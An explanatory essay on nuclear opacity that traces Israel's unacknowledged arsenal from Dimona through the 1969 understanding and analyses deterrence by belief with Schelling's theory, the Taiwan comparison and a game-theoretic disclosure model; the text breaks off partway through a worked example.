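# Nuclear opacity: deterrence by a weapon that is suspected but never acknowledged

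## What is nuclear opacity, and how did Israel come to practise it?

A state practises nuclear opacity when almost everyone believes it has nuclear weapons but it never officially confirms or denies having them. Israel is the leading case, and its policy is called *amimut* in Hebrew, which English writers often translate as "ambiguity". "Opacity" is more accurate, because hardly anyone doubts that the weapons exist, even though Israel won't admit to them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts nine states with nuclear weapons. In *Israel's NC3 Profile*, a paper on how Israel controls its arsenal, the Israeli-American historian Avner Cohen (2019) writes that Israel was the sixth state to acquire nuclear weapons and is the only one that has never openly acknowledged having them.

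States keep nuclear weapons mainly to prevent attacks, which can be done by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment makes an enemy expect to suffer after it attacks, for example by losing one of its own cities in return for taking one. Denial makes the attack fail, as when a defence system shoots down an incoming missile. A missile defence can therefore work even if the attacker does not know it exists, but punishment deters only enemies who expect it. Nuclear weapons serve almost entirely for punishment, so a state that hides them too well loses most of their usefulness.

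A state can therefore choose how much to show. A state with a declared capability tests its weapons, announces them and usually gives some account of when it would use them. It may still withhold details. Britain, for example, said in 2021 that it would stop publishing its warhead numbers, though it openly acknowledges having warheads. A state that practises full concealment hides its capability so well that others have no particular reason to suspect it. Opacity lies between the two. Enemies have good reason to believe the weapon exists and can fear it, but no government has made a statement to which anyone must respond.

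### From a hidden reactor to a suspected bomb

Israel at first concealed its nuclear programme completely. David Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister, started the programme in the 1950s, and Cohen reconstructs his reasoning in *Israel*, a 2008 book chapter. The Arab states had not accepted the outcome of the 1948 war. Israel had no alliance with an outside power and would always have less land and fewer people than its enemies, and the Holocaust had convinced Ben-Gurion that it needed its own insurance. In the early 1960s, a small group of Israeli intellectuals made a serious argument against a bomb: if Israel's neighbours responded by building their own, Israel, as the smallest country, would be the easiest to destroy. Ben-Gurion dealt with this dilemma by building everything a bomb would need while describing it, even to close colleagues, as an option for future leaders.

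Work on the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, began secretly in 1958. Ben-Gurion kept most of his cabinet and generals out of it, and much of the early money was raised abroad and never passed through the state budget. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) recounts from declassified documents that in early 1960 a group of American diplomats, including the ambassador, Ogden Reid, was flying over the desert in an Israeli helicopter when one of them asked about a large building site. Their escort, Addy Cohen of the Finance Ministry, told them it was a textile factory.

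The United States did not work out what the site was until December 1960, according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), the fullest account of the American side. Israel had by then fully concealed it from the Americans for about two years. (William Burr is an analyst at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets government records declassified.) Within months the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons before the end of the decade. Israeli officials at every level kept giving answers that the Americans found hard to believe, and the National Security Archive's *U.S. Reveals It Has Known About Israel’s Nuclear Program* describes how this annoyed them.

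Presidents Kennedy and Johnson settled on annual visits to Dimona by American scientists. The visitors concluded that the programme was peaceful, but The Irish Times' *Israel-Iran conflict* (2025) describes their inspections as increasingly limited. They never found the underground plant that produced plutonium for bombs. According to a 2024 Israeli television documentary, *The Atom and Me*, cited by CNN, the Israelis walled off the lift down to the plant before each visit. The team of July 1969, which proved to be the last, could not make a full examination. Records in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) show that some of its members partly blamed Washington, which would not back them in asking direct questions. Parts of the American government seem to have preferred not to find out what Israel was doing at Dimona.

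Cohen holds that Israel assembled its first nuclear devices in the crisis just before the Six-Day War of June 1967, and that there were two or possibly three, all improvised and untested. His evidence includes a diary entry that Munya Mardor, the founding director of Israel's weapons development authority, printed in his 1981 memoir. It describes teams assembling a "weapon system" of "perhaps fateful" value, without explaining what it was. Cohen later obtained testimony from an anonymous insider and from Yitzhak Ya'akov, the officer who had been the army's chief liaison with the nuclear project. Historians now widely accept this account, but Israel has never confirmed it.

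### What "introduce" meant

Since the mid-1960s Israeli governments have declared, at first privately and then in public, that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Levi Eshkol, Ben-Gurion's successor, gave this pledge before Israel had a bomb, so a listener could reasonably have taken it as a promise not to build one. Eshkol funded the completion of research and development but forbade a full-yield test, the last step in developing a weapon, because a test would have contradicted the pledge.

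The meaning of the pledge came into question in November 1968, when Israel was negotiating to buy F-4 Phantom aircraft. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense handling the sale, hoped Israel would in return sign the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. He asked what "introduce" meant. Warnke himself thought a state introduces nuclear weapons when it has all their physical components. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador and later its prime minister, replied that in his personal opinion a state introduces them only by testing one or by officially acknowledging them. Under that definition, a country can keep untested, unacknowledged bombs for decades without breaking its pledge. Warnke told Cohen years later that Rabin's answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

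The two men never settled the point. Burr and Cohen (2014), who published a fuller set of the documents, found that Johnson had told Warnke to back off. The Phantom sale went ahead despite the disagreement, and each government reserved its own interpretation in the closing letters. Opacity owes a good deal to this dispute over a verb's meaning, because Rabin's reading turned what sounded like a pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons into a rule against making them visible.

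### The 1969 understanding

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, his senior officials were alarmed by Israel's nuclear progress. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, thought Israel might have both weapons and missiles within the year. In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a secret study of the options, National Security Study Memorandum 40. The State Department and the Pentagon agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop short of a weapon. They disagreed about how hard to push, and above all about whether to threaten to withhold the Phantoms, which Israel had bought but not yet received. Laird's deputy, David Packard, wrote in July that failing to exert pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

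Nixon would not use the aircraft as leverage, so when Packard and Elliot Richardson of the State Department met Rabin on 29 July, they could express deep concern but make no threats. They asked him whether Israel would sign the treaty, whether it would confirm that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and whether it would hold back its Jericho ballistic missile for three years. Rabin gave no substantive answer to any of these questions.

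Meanwhile Kissinger had been distinguishing the danger of Israel having nuclear weapons from the danger of the world knowing it had them, which his colleagues tended to treat as one. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," he wrote on a draft memorandum to Nixon that month. The State Department similarly worried that if the world came to know Israel as a nuclear power, it would hold the United States responsible. The Americans could probably no longer prevent Israel from having the weapons, but they might still prevent public knowledge of them if Israel helped.

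Nixon met Golda Meir, who had succeeded Eshkol, alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. No record of the conversation has come to light in either country. Historians have reconstructed what they call the 1969 understanding from what people wrote and did afterwards. Kissinger, who was in another meeting at the time, later reminded Nixon of having told Meir that the main American concern was that Israel not visibly introduce nuclear weapons or undertake a test programme. The National Security Archive's editors summarise Meir's side of the bargain as "no test, no declaration, no visibility". Cohen and Burr think that Meir probably admitted, tacitly or outright, that Israel already had a weapons capability, but they call this informed speculation.

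The aftermath is much better documented. In early October Rabin at last answered the three questions, saying that Israel would not become a nuclear power, that it would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972, and that its next government would consider the treaty. Kissinger asked how a nation could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger still advised Nixon to accept the wording, because it would put on file "a rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling the lower-ranking officials responsible for them, who were still trying to arrange another that summer. Five years later the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had a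 bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

The pressure stopped so abruptly that it is hard to doubt some such understanding existed. Its exact terms are less certain, because they come largely from Kissinger, who had to guess at some of them. On any reading, though, Nixon and Meir were settling what the United States, as Israel's ally, could tolerate. Nothing in the surviving record suggests that they chose silence as the best way to frighten Egypt or Syria. Any deterrence Israel got from the arsenal would have to come from what its enemies worked out for themselves. Cohen thinks the bargain only partly explains the silence, because diplomatic convenience cannot account for how loyally Israeli society has kept it.

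### The features of opaque proliferation

In 1990 Cohen and Benjamin Frankel gave a general description of what they called opaque proliferation. A state that acquires nuclear weapons this way does not acknowledge any test or admit to having the weapons. It makes no explicit nuclear threats, publishes no doctrine for using the weapons and has no open debate about them at home.

Israel closely fits this description. It has never acknowledged a nuclear test. In 1979 an American Vela satellite detected a flash over the southern oceans that some scientists attribute to an Israeli test, but nobody has proved it, and the relevant documents remain classified. Cohen finds no case of an explicit Israeli nuclear threat. Israel clearly has ideas about what the weapons are for. At a closed meeting in 1962, Ben-Gurion decided that the army would stay conventional, and the nuclear programme became a national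 insurance policy under the prime minister's control. None of this is official public knowledge. The small antinuclear movement of the early 1960s disappeared after the 1967 war, and no comparable debate replaced it.

A state with no nuclear weapons could satisfy every item on the Cohen–Frankel list. Portugal, for example, has never tested a nuclear weapon, admitted to having one or threatened to use one. All five features concern what a state refrains from doing, but opacity also requires others to believe that the state has the bomb. Israel has had to stay silent while sustaining that belief, though each makes the other harder.

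### Keeping the silence, keeping the belief

Israel maintains its silence at home through military censorship. The censors do not let the media refer to the country's nuclear weapons as a fact, so journalists attribute whatever they print to "foreign sources". A recent example is ynet's Hebrew article *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* ("New round structure at Dimona", 2026). It gives a foreign estimate of the number of warheads, discusses the aircraft, missiles and submarines that might carry them, prints satellite pictures of the reactor site, and states that the censor approved the details. Israelis are evidently free to read such claims as long as their own media do not assert them as fact. IsraelInfo's Russian-language report *Израиль хвастается десятками ядерных боеголовок* ("Israel boasts of dozens of nuclear warheads") argued that when many outlets run such a story at once with the censor's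 approval, somebody must want it published, though this is only a reasonable guess.

Officials repeat the formula without elaborating. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, quotes David Danieli of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission telling the newspaper *Haaretz* in 2010 that Israel "neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement". For many years the commission also helped to hide the weapons project. From 1966 its director also ran the Minhal, the secret body that managed the project. Foreign governments also help to maintain the opacity. Kristensen and Korda (2022) observe that Western governments normally leave Israel out when they describe the nuclear-armed states.

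Despite Israel's secrecy, there is considerable evidence that it has nuclear weapons. Its weapons capability was an open secret by 1970. The largest single addition to the evidence came in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave *The Sunday Times* of London photographs and descriptions of the site, as NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* recounts. According to Cohen, the worldwide consensus that Israel had a small but advanced weapons programme dates from this disclosure. Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu and a court sent him to prison for 18 years, which tended to support his account. Kristensen and Norris (2014), in *Israel’s Nuclear Weapons, 2014*, judged that declassified American records had significantly strengthened the case since 2002.

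Israeli leaders have also made remarks suggesting that the country has nuclear weapons. In December 2006 Ehud Olmert, the prime minister, told a German television interviewer that Iran was aspiring to have nuclear weapons "as America, France, Israel, Russia". His office denied that he had admitted anything, and Israel's policy did not change. In July 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, a joke that works only if the audience knows what was being built in 1960. Olmert's remark may well have been a slip, but Netanyahu's almost certainly wasn't. Both are much weaker evidence than Vanunu's photographs, but they remind people of something they already think, and they do Israel no diplomatic harm because a hint is easy to disown.

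### What outsiders believe now

Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists currently estimate that Israel has about 90 nuclear warheads. They published the estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, and Israel National News' *Study* (2026) reports that their figure has barely changed since 2021. They based it on satellite images, declassified and leaked government documents, estimates of plutonium production, and an analysis of which Israeli weapons could carry a nuclear warhead.

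Plutonium sets the ceiling. A reactor makes it at a rate that depends on the reactor's power, and outsiders do not know the power at which Dimona has really run. The authors of *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964-2020* (2021) therefore modelled the behaviour of neutrons in the core and arrived at a total of 830 kilograms by the end of 2020, give or take 100. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put the stock at 800 to 1,000 kilograms in early 2025. That could in theory supply between 160 and 250 warheads, which implies four to five kilograms in each:

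800 kg ÷ 5 kg = 160 warheads; 1,000 kg ÷ 4 kg = 250 warheads.

Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think the arsenal is smaller than this, because a state need not turn all its plutonium into bombs and has little use for bombs it cannot deliver. They count up to 50 Jericho missiles, with 25 to 50 mobile launchers, and also consider the fighter aircraft and the six Dolphin-class submarines, which by some assessments can carry nuclear cruise missiles. For example, an older SIPRI estimate, which the Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites, adds 50 missile warheads and 30 aircraft bombs to reach 80 weapons. At four to five kilograms each, 90 warheads would use 360 to 450 kilograms of plutonium, perhaps half of what Israel is thought to have. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle suggest that Israel is holding some of the rest as a strategic reserve.

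The count of delivery systems is the weaker part of the method because it depends on judging which missiles and aircraft have a nuclear role, which outsiders cannot check. Other estimates have ranged widely. Colin Powell, the former American secretary of state, put the arsenal at 200, and some experts thought that Israel had 400 weapons by the late 1990s. In *Israeli nuclear forces*, an earlier SIPRI chapter, Kristensen and Korda judge even 300 probably too high. SIPRI's own figure for January 2026 is also about 90, but this is weak confirmation because Kristensen is an author of both estimates. Tritium, a radioactive gas used in advanced warheads, provides a better check. It decays within years, so a state must keep making it, and the 2021 reactor study found that Dimona could produce enough for about a hundred such weapons.

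Dimona, the site that outsiders have watched longest, remains partly unexplained. Satellite images show its largest building project in decades, including, in 2026, a circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Kristensen and Korda think a new heavy-water reactor for making plutonium is one possibility, while Kristensen and Knight-Boyle stress that there is no evidence yet that the structure is a reactor. Photographs may eventually settle that question, but they will not show what would make Israel use its nuclear weapons, and Israel has published nothing on that subject.

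## How can a weapon that nobody admits to owning deter anyone?

The obvious way to make an enemy expect punishment is to announce it, and by that standard Israel's silence looks self-defeating. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that a threat and the commitment behind it both "have to be communicated". For example, a kidnapper who cannot reach the victim's family cannot expect a ransom.

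Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is the best-known illustration of why a secret weapon fails to deter. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy all human and animal life if nuclear weapons strike the country, but has told nobody. An American general, unaware of the machine, orders a bomber attack. Strangelove, the president's adviser, protests that the point of such a machine is lost "if you keep it a secret". Dan Lindley (2009) draws a strict lesson: "No threats made, no fear created." Princeton University's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), written for a game theory course, also calls secrecy the machine's crucial flaw, and finds the same mistake in the American Plan R, which lets a junior commander retaliate if an attack on Washington kills the president. The plan could have discouraged a surprise attack, but the Americans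 never told the Soviets about it.

The real Soviet Union later did something similar. In November 1984 it tested Perimetr, a partly automated system for launching a retaliatory strike, and went out of its way to hide it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*, Colonel Valery Yarynich of the Strategic Rocket Forces objected to his superiors that the secrecy was irrational and contradicted deterrence theory. It probably did less harm than in the film, because the Americans already knew about the Soviet missiles and feared them.

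### Belief without a declaration

In all these cases the enemy did not know about the weapon or system. Israel's enemies do know, or think they do, and that is enough for Schelling's argument. He wrote that a threat works if the other side believes it, and that some of the evidence for it may have to travel "by newspaper or hearsay, or be demonstrated by actions". In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he says that violence influences people when they believe an opponent can still inflict or withhold it. The opponent need not have described it to them, so Lindley's version is too strict.

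In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies London's anarchists with explosives carries a flask of nitroglycerin and keeps his hand on the detonator to protect himself from the police. He explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would set it off.

A government's declaration that it has a weapon is not especially good evidence that it does, because governments can lie. The Princeton University guide suggests that a country could announce a doomsday machine and build an impressive control room without installing any bombs. This might deter very well until a reporter discovered the truth. Vanunu's photographs were harder to dismiss than any announcement would have been, since Israel plainly did not want them published.

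*Israel's nuclear amimut policy and its consequences* (2015) treats Israel as a puzzle for deterrence theory, which requires a state to communicate its capability and intent. Israel never did so, yet the article holds that it has deterred enemies from attacking it with unconventional weapons. Whether it has is a historical question, but the theoretical puzzle mostly disappears if an enemy can learn of the capability from satellites, spies and defectors.

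### The basic condition

A simple inequality shows how much belief is enough. Let G be what an attacker expects to gain, p the chance it gives to the weapon's existing, q the chance that this particular act would trigger the weapon if it does exist, and L what the attacker would lose. The attacker holds back if

p × q × L > G.

The textbook inequality in *Deterrence theory* has the same form but multiplies the benefit of an attack by its chance of success, which G already takes into account here. All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so the truth about the weapon matters only if it affects them.

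Suppose that G is 1, L is 1,000 and q is 0.01. The left side is then p × 0.01 × 1,000, or 10p, which exceeds 1 when p is greater than 0.1. An attacker who thinks the country is probably unarmed, and probably wouldn't use the weapon if it had one, should still hold back if it puts the chance that the weapon exists at 11%. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that unlikely threats may deter if the potential losses are high. The doomsday machine fails the same test because its p is zero, which makes the product zero even though L is as large as a loss can be and q is close to 1 because the machine is automatic.

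The table below keeps G at 1 and L at 1,000 and varies the other two. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | p | q | p × q × L | Does the attacker hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully concealed weapon, major attack | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Opaque weapon, major attack | 0.95 | 0.01 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Declared weapon, major attack | 1 | 0.01 | 10 | Yes |
| Opaque weapon, border raid | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.095 | No |
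| Declared weapon, border raid | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | No |
| Declared weapon, believed red line against raids | 1 | 0.002 | 2 | Yes |

Moving from full concealment to opacity makes an enormous difference because it raises p close to 1, so a declaration can then raise p very little. A declaration can help much more by raising q, but only if the enemy believes what the state says about when it would use the weapon. Under Israel's policy, p is high and q is uncertain, because its enemies are fairly sure it has the bomb but have to guess what would make Israel use it.

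The condition treats L and q as independent, but a very large L can make q smaller. Schelling observes that a threat is too large to deter only if its size makes it hard to believe, and compares nuclear destruction for small misdemeanours to prison for overtime parking. Leaders also don't think in probabilities like 0.0001, and with L this large, a tiny change in q can change whether the condition holds. The inequality is best used to see which beliefs matter, and it cannot predict whether a given enemy will attack.

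It also assumes that an enemy who holds back will be safe. Fuhrmann lists this as a requirement of deterrence, alongside the ability to punish and some chance of using it, and says theorists often leave it implicit. Suppose an enemy is certain the weapon exists and puts the chance of being struck at 0.01 if it attacks and 0.0095 if it does not. Attacking then adds only 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5 to its expected loss, which is less than the gain of 1, so it attacks. Fuhrmann thinks nuclear-armed states usually meet this requirement easily, because few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear strike.

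### What a declaration adds

If deterrence depends mostly on what adversaries believe, why do other nuclear states declare their weapons? One effect of declaring them is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the weapons exist, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Every government in the Middle East may have privately concluded that Israel has the bomb. But while Israel stays silent, each can still act in public as though the question were open, and its citizens and rivals cannot be sure what it has decided to accept. An announcement would end that ambiguity at once. It would also give Israel some assurance that its enemies had taken the weapon into account, which it now has to infer.

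A declaration can also state a red line. Schelling thought threats should leave as little room for discretion as possible, because once a vague threat has failed, both sides will look for a way to keep it from being carried out. In *The Art of Commitment*, he gives the example of Berlin, where Western troops occupied the clearly defined western sectors and the Soviets did not dare to enter them. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was much vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments could decide that they had no obligation to knock it down. Schelling suspected the Soviets had counted on this.

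There is also a reasonable case for vagueness, because a precise line shows an enemy how far it can safely go. The Princeton University guide warns of "salami tactics", a series of attacks each too small to set off the response. Matthew Costlow (2021), in *Believe It or Not*, defends American policy on these grounds. The United States openly has nuclear weapons but says only that it would consider using them in "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests, and leaves its enemies to work out what counts as extreme. A declared arsenal can therefore have a blurred q too. Costlow also argues that clear statements may achieve little because enemies don't believe them. He cites the doubts that Chinese and Indian officials reportedly have about each other's promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

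A public threat also puts a state's reputation at stake. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa (Taiwan). Schelling reads it as a ceremony that strengthened an existing obligation, because the United States could no longer back down without an intolerable loss of prestige. Israel cannot bind itself this way with a weapon it does not acknowledge, because it would break no promise by choosing not to use it.

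Finally, announcing a bomb forces other governments to respond. In 1961 Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In 1974 the American ambassador in Tehran understood the Shah of Iran to be warning that Iran could not stand idly by if Israel or Egypt got nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann cites both as attempts to keep rivals from getting the bomb. If Israel had announced a bomb while Nasser was in power, he would have had to start an expensive and dangerous programme or publicly go back on his word. Israel's silence let him avoid both. An announcement would have created a similar problem for Israel's allies, which the 1969 understanding spared Washington.

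So a state may choose opacity because it avoids drawing lines or challenging rivals openly. Without a declared line, a government can decide in each crisis whether one has been crossed, and can hold back without looking weak. Its rivals also have less cause to arm if it has not challenged them. But opacity deters anything short of a major attack less well, and q was already low there. It suits a weapon that a state keeps for the worst case and does not want to use for everyday bargaining.

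### Doubt about the weapon and doubt about the will to use it

American policy on Taiwan, known as strategic ambiguity, resembles Israeli opacity, but the United States leaves its intention open, while Israel officially leaves open its capability. Washington tries to deter China from taking the island by force while, as Small Wars Journal describes it, declining to promise a military response. Nobody in Beijing doubts that the United States has the ships, aircraft and warheads to intervene, so in the inequality p is 1 and all the doubt is about q.

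When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping asked whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump told reporters he had answered, "I don't talk about that." The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) contrasts this with Joe Biden's pledges to defend the island, and reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied that anything had changed. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the senior American envoy in Beijing also said the policy was the same after Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September.

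Here too there may be a good reason for withholding a commitment. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* presents a formal model of the Taiwan case, in which China attacks if the United States stays neutral, but Taiwan spends less on its own defence if the United States promises protection. The model's solution is ambiguity in a sense that goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg, uncertainty to which people cannot attach a definite probability. Each side then prepares for the case it would like least, so China acts as if the Americans will fight and Taiwan acts as if they won't. But this works only while the protector is sufficiently stronger than its rival. As China approaches parity, the United States in the model makes a firm commitment to keep Taiwan from changing sides, even though this weakens deterrence.

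The result depends on both governments assuming the worst. A more optimistic government in Beijing would read the same silence as permission. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* makes roughly this objection, arguing that ambiguity now obscures American resolve and invites miscalculation.

Israel is better placed to stay silent than the United States is over Taiwan. Schelling distinguishes threats to defend one's homeland, which are believable "even if unspoken", from threats to fight abroad, which a state has to make believable. An Israeli prime minister doesn't need to explain that a country about to be destroyed might use every weapon it has. An American president has to persuade Beijing that the United States would risk war with a nuclear power over Taiwan, and a remark to a reporter can change how likely that looks. Doubt about a capability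 also tends to shrink as evidence accumulates. Outsiders have steadily learned more about Dimona, but they can't directly observe a president's intentions.

### Deterring without a finished weapon

If deterrence depends on belief, a state might gain some deterrence before it has a bomb. Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence and describes three ways to achieve it.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if others provoke it. General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia made such a threat in 1977, when he said that whether his country made an atomic bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The aggressor's only punishment is having to live with another nuclear power, which is a fairly small loss, but the threat is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear attack.

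Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, in that the state would build a bomb during the war and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan. Everyone knows it has no nuclear weapons, but in 1999 the American Defense Intelligence Agency judged that it could make at least a crude one within a year.

The remaining route, deterrence by doubt, is the closest to opacity. The state has no bomb but lets its enemies suspect that it might have one, so they cannot rule out immediate retaliation. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, feared that Saddam Hussein might already have a nuclear device. Iraq had begun a crash programme the previous August and hoped to have a weapon by April. The coalition attacked in February anyway, and President Bush declared Kuwait liberated four days later. Iraq's enemies did take a possible bomb into account,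 as Fuhrmann says, but it is hard to count this as a success for deterrence.

Fuhrmann does not count Israel after 1967 as a latent nuclear power, because it had assembled bombs and other countries treated it as a nuclear state. Counting it as one would make weaponless deterrence look more effective than it is.

Many strategists doubt that latent deterrence works at all. Kenneth Waltz, a leading international relations theorist, thought that the mere capacity to build a bomb would invite instability. Colin Gray called a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, objected that it relied on every potential aggressor being wise enough to think several moves ahead. More recently, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that latency "by itself provides few security benefits".

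Fuhrmann accepts much of this. Delay is a serious weakness because an attacker may win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in little more than a month. People also give less weight to future punishments. Building a bomb is expensive and can bring sanctions, so enemies may doubt that a state will go through with it. Fuhrmann nevertheless thinks latent deterrence can work if the stakes are high and the state has a known programme for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The programme has to be known because an enemy cannot respond to a capability it has not noticed. In the early 1980s Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme, and only Argentina made other governments worry about proliferation.

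Israel's weapons are already assembled, so these objections about delay mostly don't apply to it. But the danger of a preventive attack arises earlier, while a state is still building its weapons. Fuhrmann considers this danger especially acute in deterrence by doubt. He and Sarah Kreps have counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. In the worked example, a p just above 0.1 was enough to deter. But an enemy that puts p at 0.1 today and expects it to reach 1 within a few years has a reason to attack now, and that reason grows stronger the more it fears the finished weapon.

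## When does a state gain more from doubt than from disclosure?

Once a state has finished its bomb, an enemy can no longer prevent this by attacking early, and the state could prove it has the bomb by letting inspectors see it. If enemies attack only unarmed states, disclosure seems the safest choice, and silence suggests weakness. Suppose four states have 100, 50, 10 and no warheads, and each can prove what it has. The state with 100 will disclose its arsenal, because otherwise its enemies would assume it had something closer to the average. A silent state can now have 50 at most, so the state with 50 discloses too, and then the state with 10. Only the unarmed state is still silent, and its enemies can infer that it has no warheads. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman published an early analysis of it in 1981. By this logic, an armed Israel should have revealed its weapons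 decades ago, and its enemies should have taken its silence to mean that it had none.

In his 1992 book chapter *How (and When) to Communicate to Enemies*, the economist Joel Sobel studied when countries want their enemies to know how strong they are. Taking each country's strength as given, he showed formally that weak countries gain from ambiguity, because doubt about their strength may deter an enemy. Strong countries dislike ambiguity because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. But an unarmed state can hide only if some armed states also stay silent, and those states need their own reason to do so.

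*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) presents a model in which the weak country can build weapons, so its decision to arm can depend on whether anyone will be able to see the result.

### The players and their choices

A big power, known to be armed, faces a small state that starts without advanced weapons. The small state's leader is either "normal" or "crazy". A crazy leader is rational but values the weapons more in peacetime than a normal one does, and might, for example, share them with terrorists. Inspectors can establish without error whether the state has weapons, but not which type of leader it has. Economists call the checkable fact hard information and the leader's type soft information, and the unravelling argument applies only to hard information.

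Each leader first learns its own type privately. The big power may then send a non-binding message that costs nothing to send. The small state decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, learns privately whether it has worked, and then admits or refuses inspectors. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

The table shows the payoffs, using numbers invented only to illustrate the model. The big power's gain from attacking, a, is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the small state does not know it. Attacking an armed state rather than an unarmed one lowers the big power's payoff by 1 (c in the paper). Leaving a state armed lowers it by 0.2 if the state's leader is normal (d_n) and by 1.2 if the leader is crazy (d_z), a loss the big power avoids by attacking. The small state loses 2 if it is attacked while unarmed and 1 if it is attacked while armed.

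| | Small state is armed | Small state is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | Big power: a − 1; small state: −1 | Big power: a; small state: −2 |
| Big power holds back | Big power: −0.2 or −1.2; normal small state: 0 | Both: 0 |

The chance of a crazy leader is 0.1, so the average danger from an armed state is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.3. Attacking an armed state is therefore worthwhile if a − 1 is greater than −0.3, which means the gain a must be above 0.7. Baliga and Sjöström call a big power with such a gain a hawk, and it attacks whether or not its target is armed. A dove has a negative a and would rather not attack even an unarmed state. An opportunist has a gain between 0 and 0.7 and attacks only unarmed states. With these numbers, 15% of possible big powers are hawks, 35% are opportunists and 50% are doves.

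Only opportunists can be deterred or have a use for inspectors, because the inspectors' findings would not change what a hawk or a dove does.

### Why an armed state may stay silent

If the big power became certain that an armed leader was crazy, it would attack whenever a − 1 was greater than −1.2, which means whenever its gain, a, was above −0.2. That is true of 60% of possible big powers, including some doves. Weapons that discourage attack while the leader's type is unknown would therefore encourage it if the leader were known to be crazy.

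Suppose everyone expects small states to refuse inspections. If an armed state unexpectedly invites inspectors in, the big power may conclude that the state's leader is crazy, and then the demonstration backfires. Normal leaders therefore keep their weapons hidden. Unarmed states can then refuse inspections without revealing that they are unarmed, so the unravelling never starts.

This depends on the big power interpreting an unexpected disclosure in the worst way, which might seem arbitrary. Baliga and Sjöström defend the assumption by arguing that if revealing weapons did reduce the risk of attack, a crazy leader would gain most from it, because such a leader benefits more from keeping its weapons without being attacked. The big power therefore has reason to suspect that a leader who reveals weapons is crazy. They also describe a "tough dove", a big power that doesn't want to attack an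 unarmed state but would attack an armed one even at the ordinary level of suspicion about its leader. If such big powers exist, revealing a weapon is dangerous even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the leader.

The model always has another equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, in which armed states reveal their weapons. Because everyone expects them to, disclosure doesn't suggest that a state is crazy, and refusing inspections shows that it is unarmed. Disclosure is therefore alarming in one equilibrium and reassuring in the other. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium two governments will end up in.

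### A worked example

Suppose a programme succeeds with probability 0.8. A normal leader cares about its normalised cost, which is the programme's cost divided by the product of its chance of success and the loss that weapons recover. We set this at 0.38 and ignore the cost of inspections.

Under full disclosure, every big power except a dove attacks a state it can see is unarmed, so an unarmed state faces a 50% risk of attack. Showing weapons cuts that risk to 15%. Both kinds of leader therefore invest in weapons, and the small state ends up armed 80% of the time. The overall chance of attack is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%.

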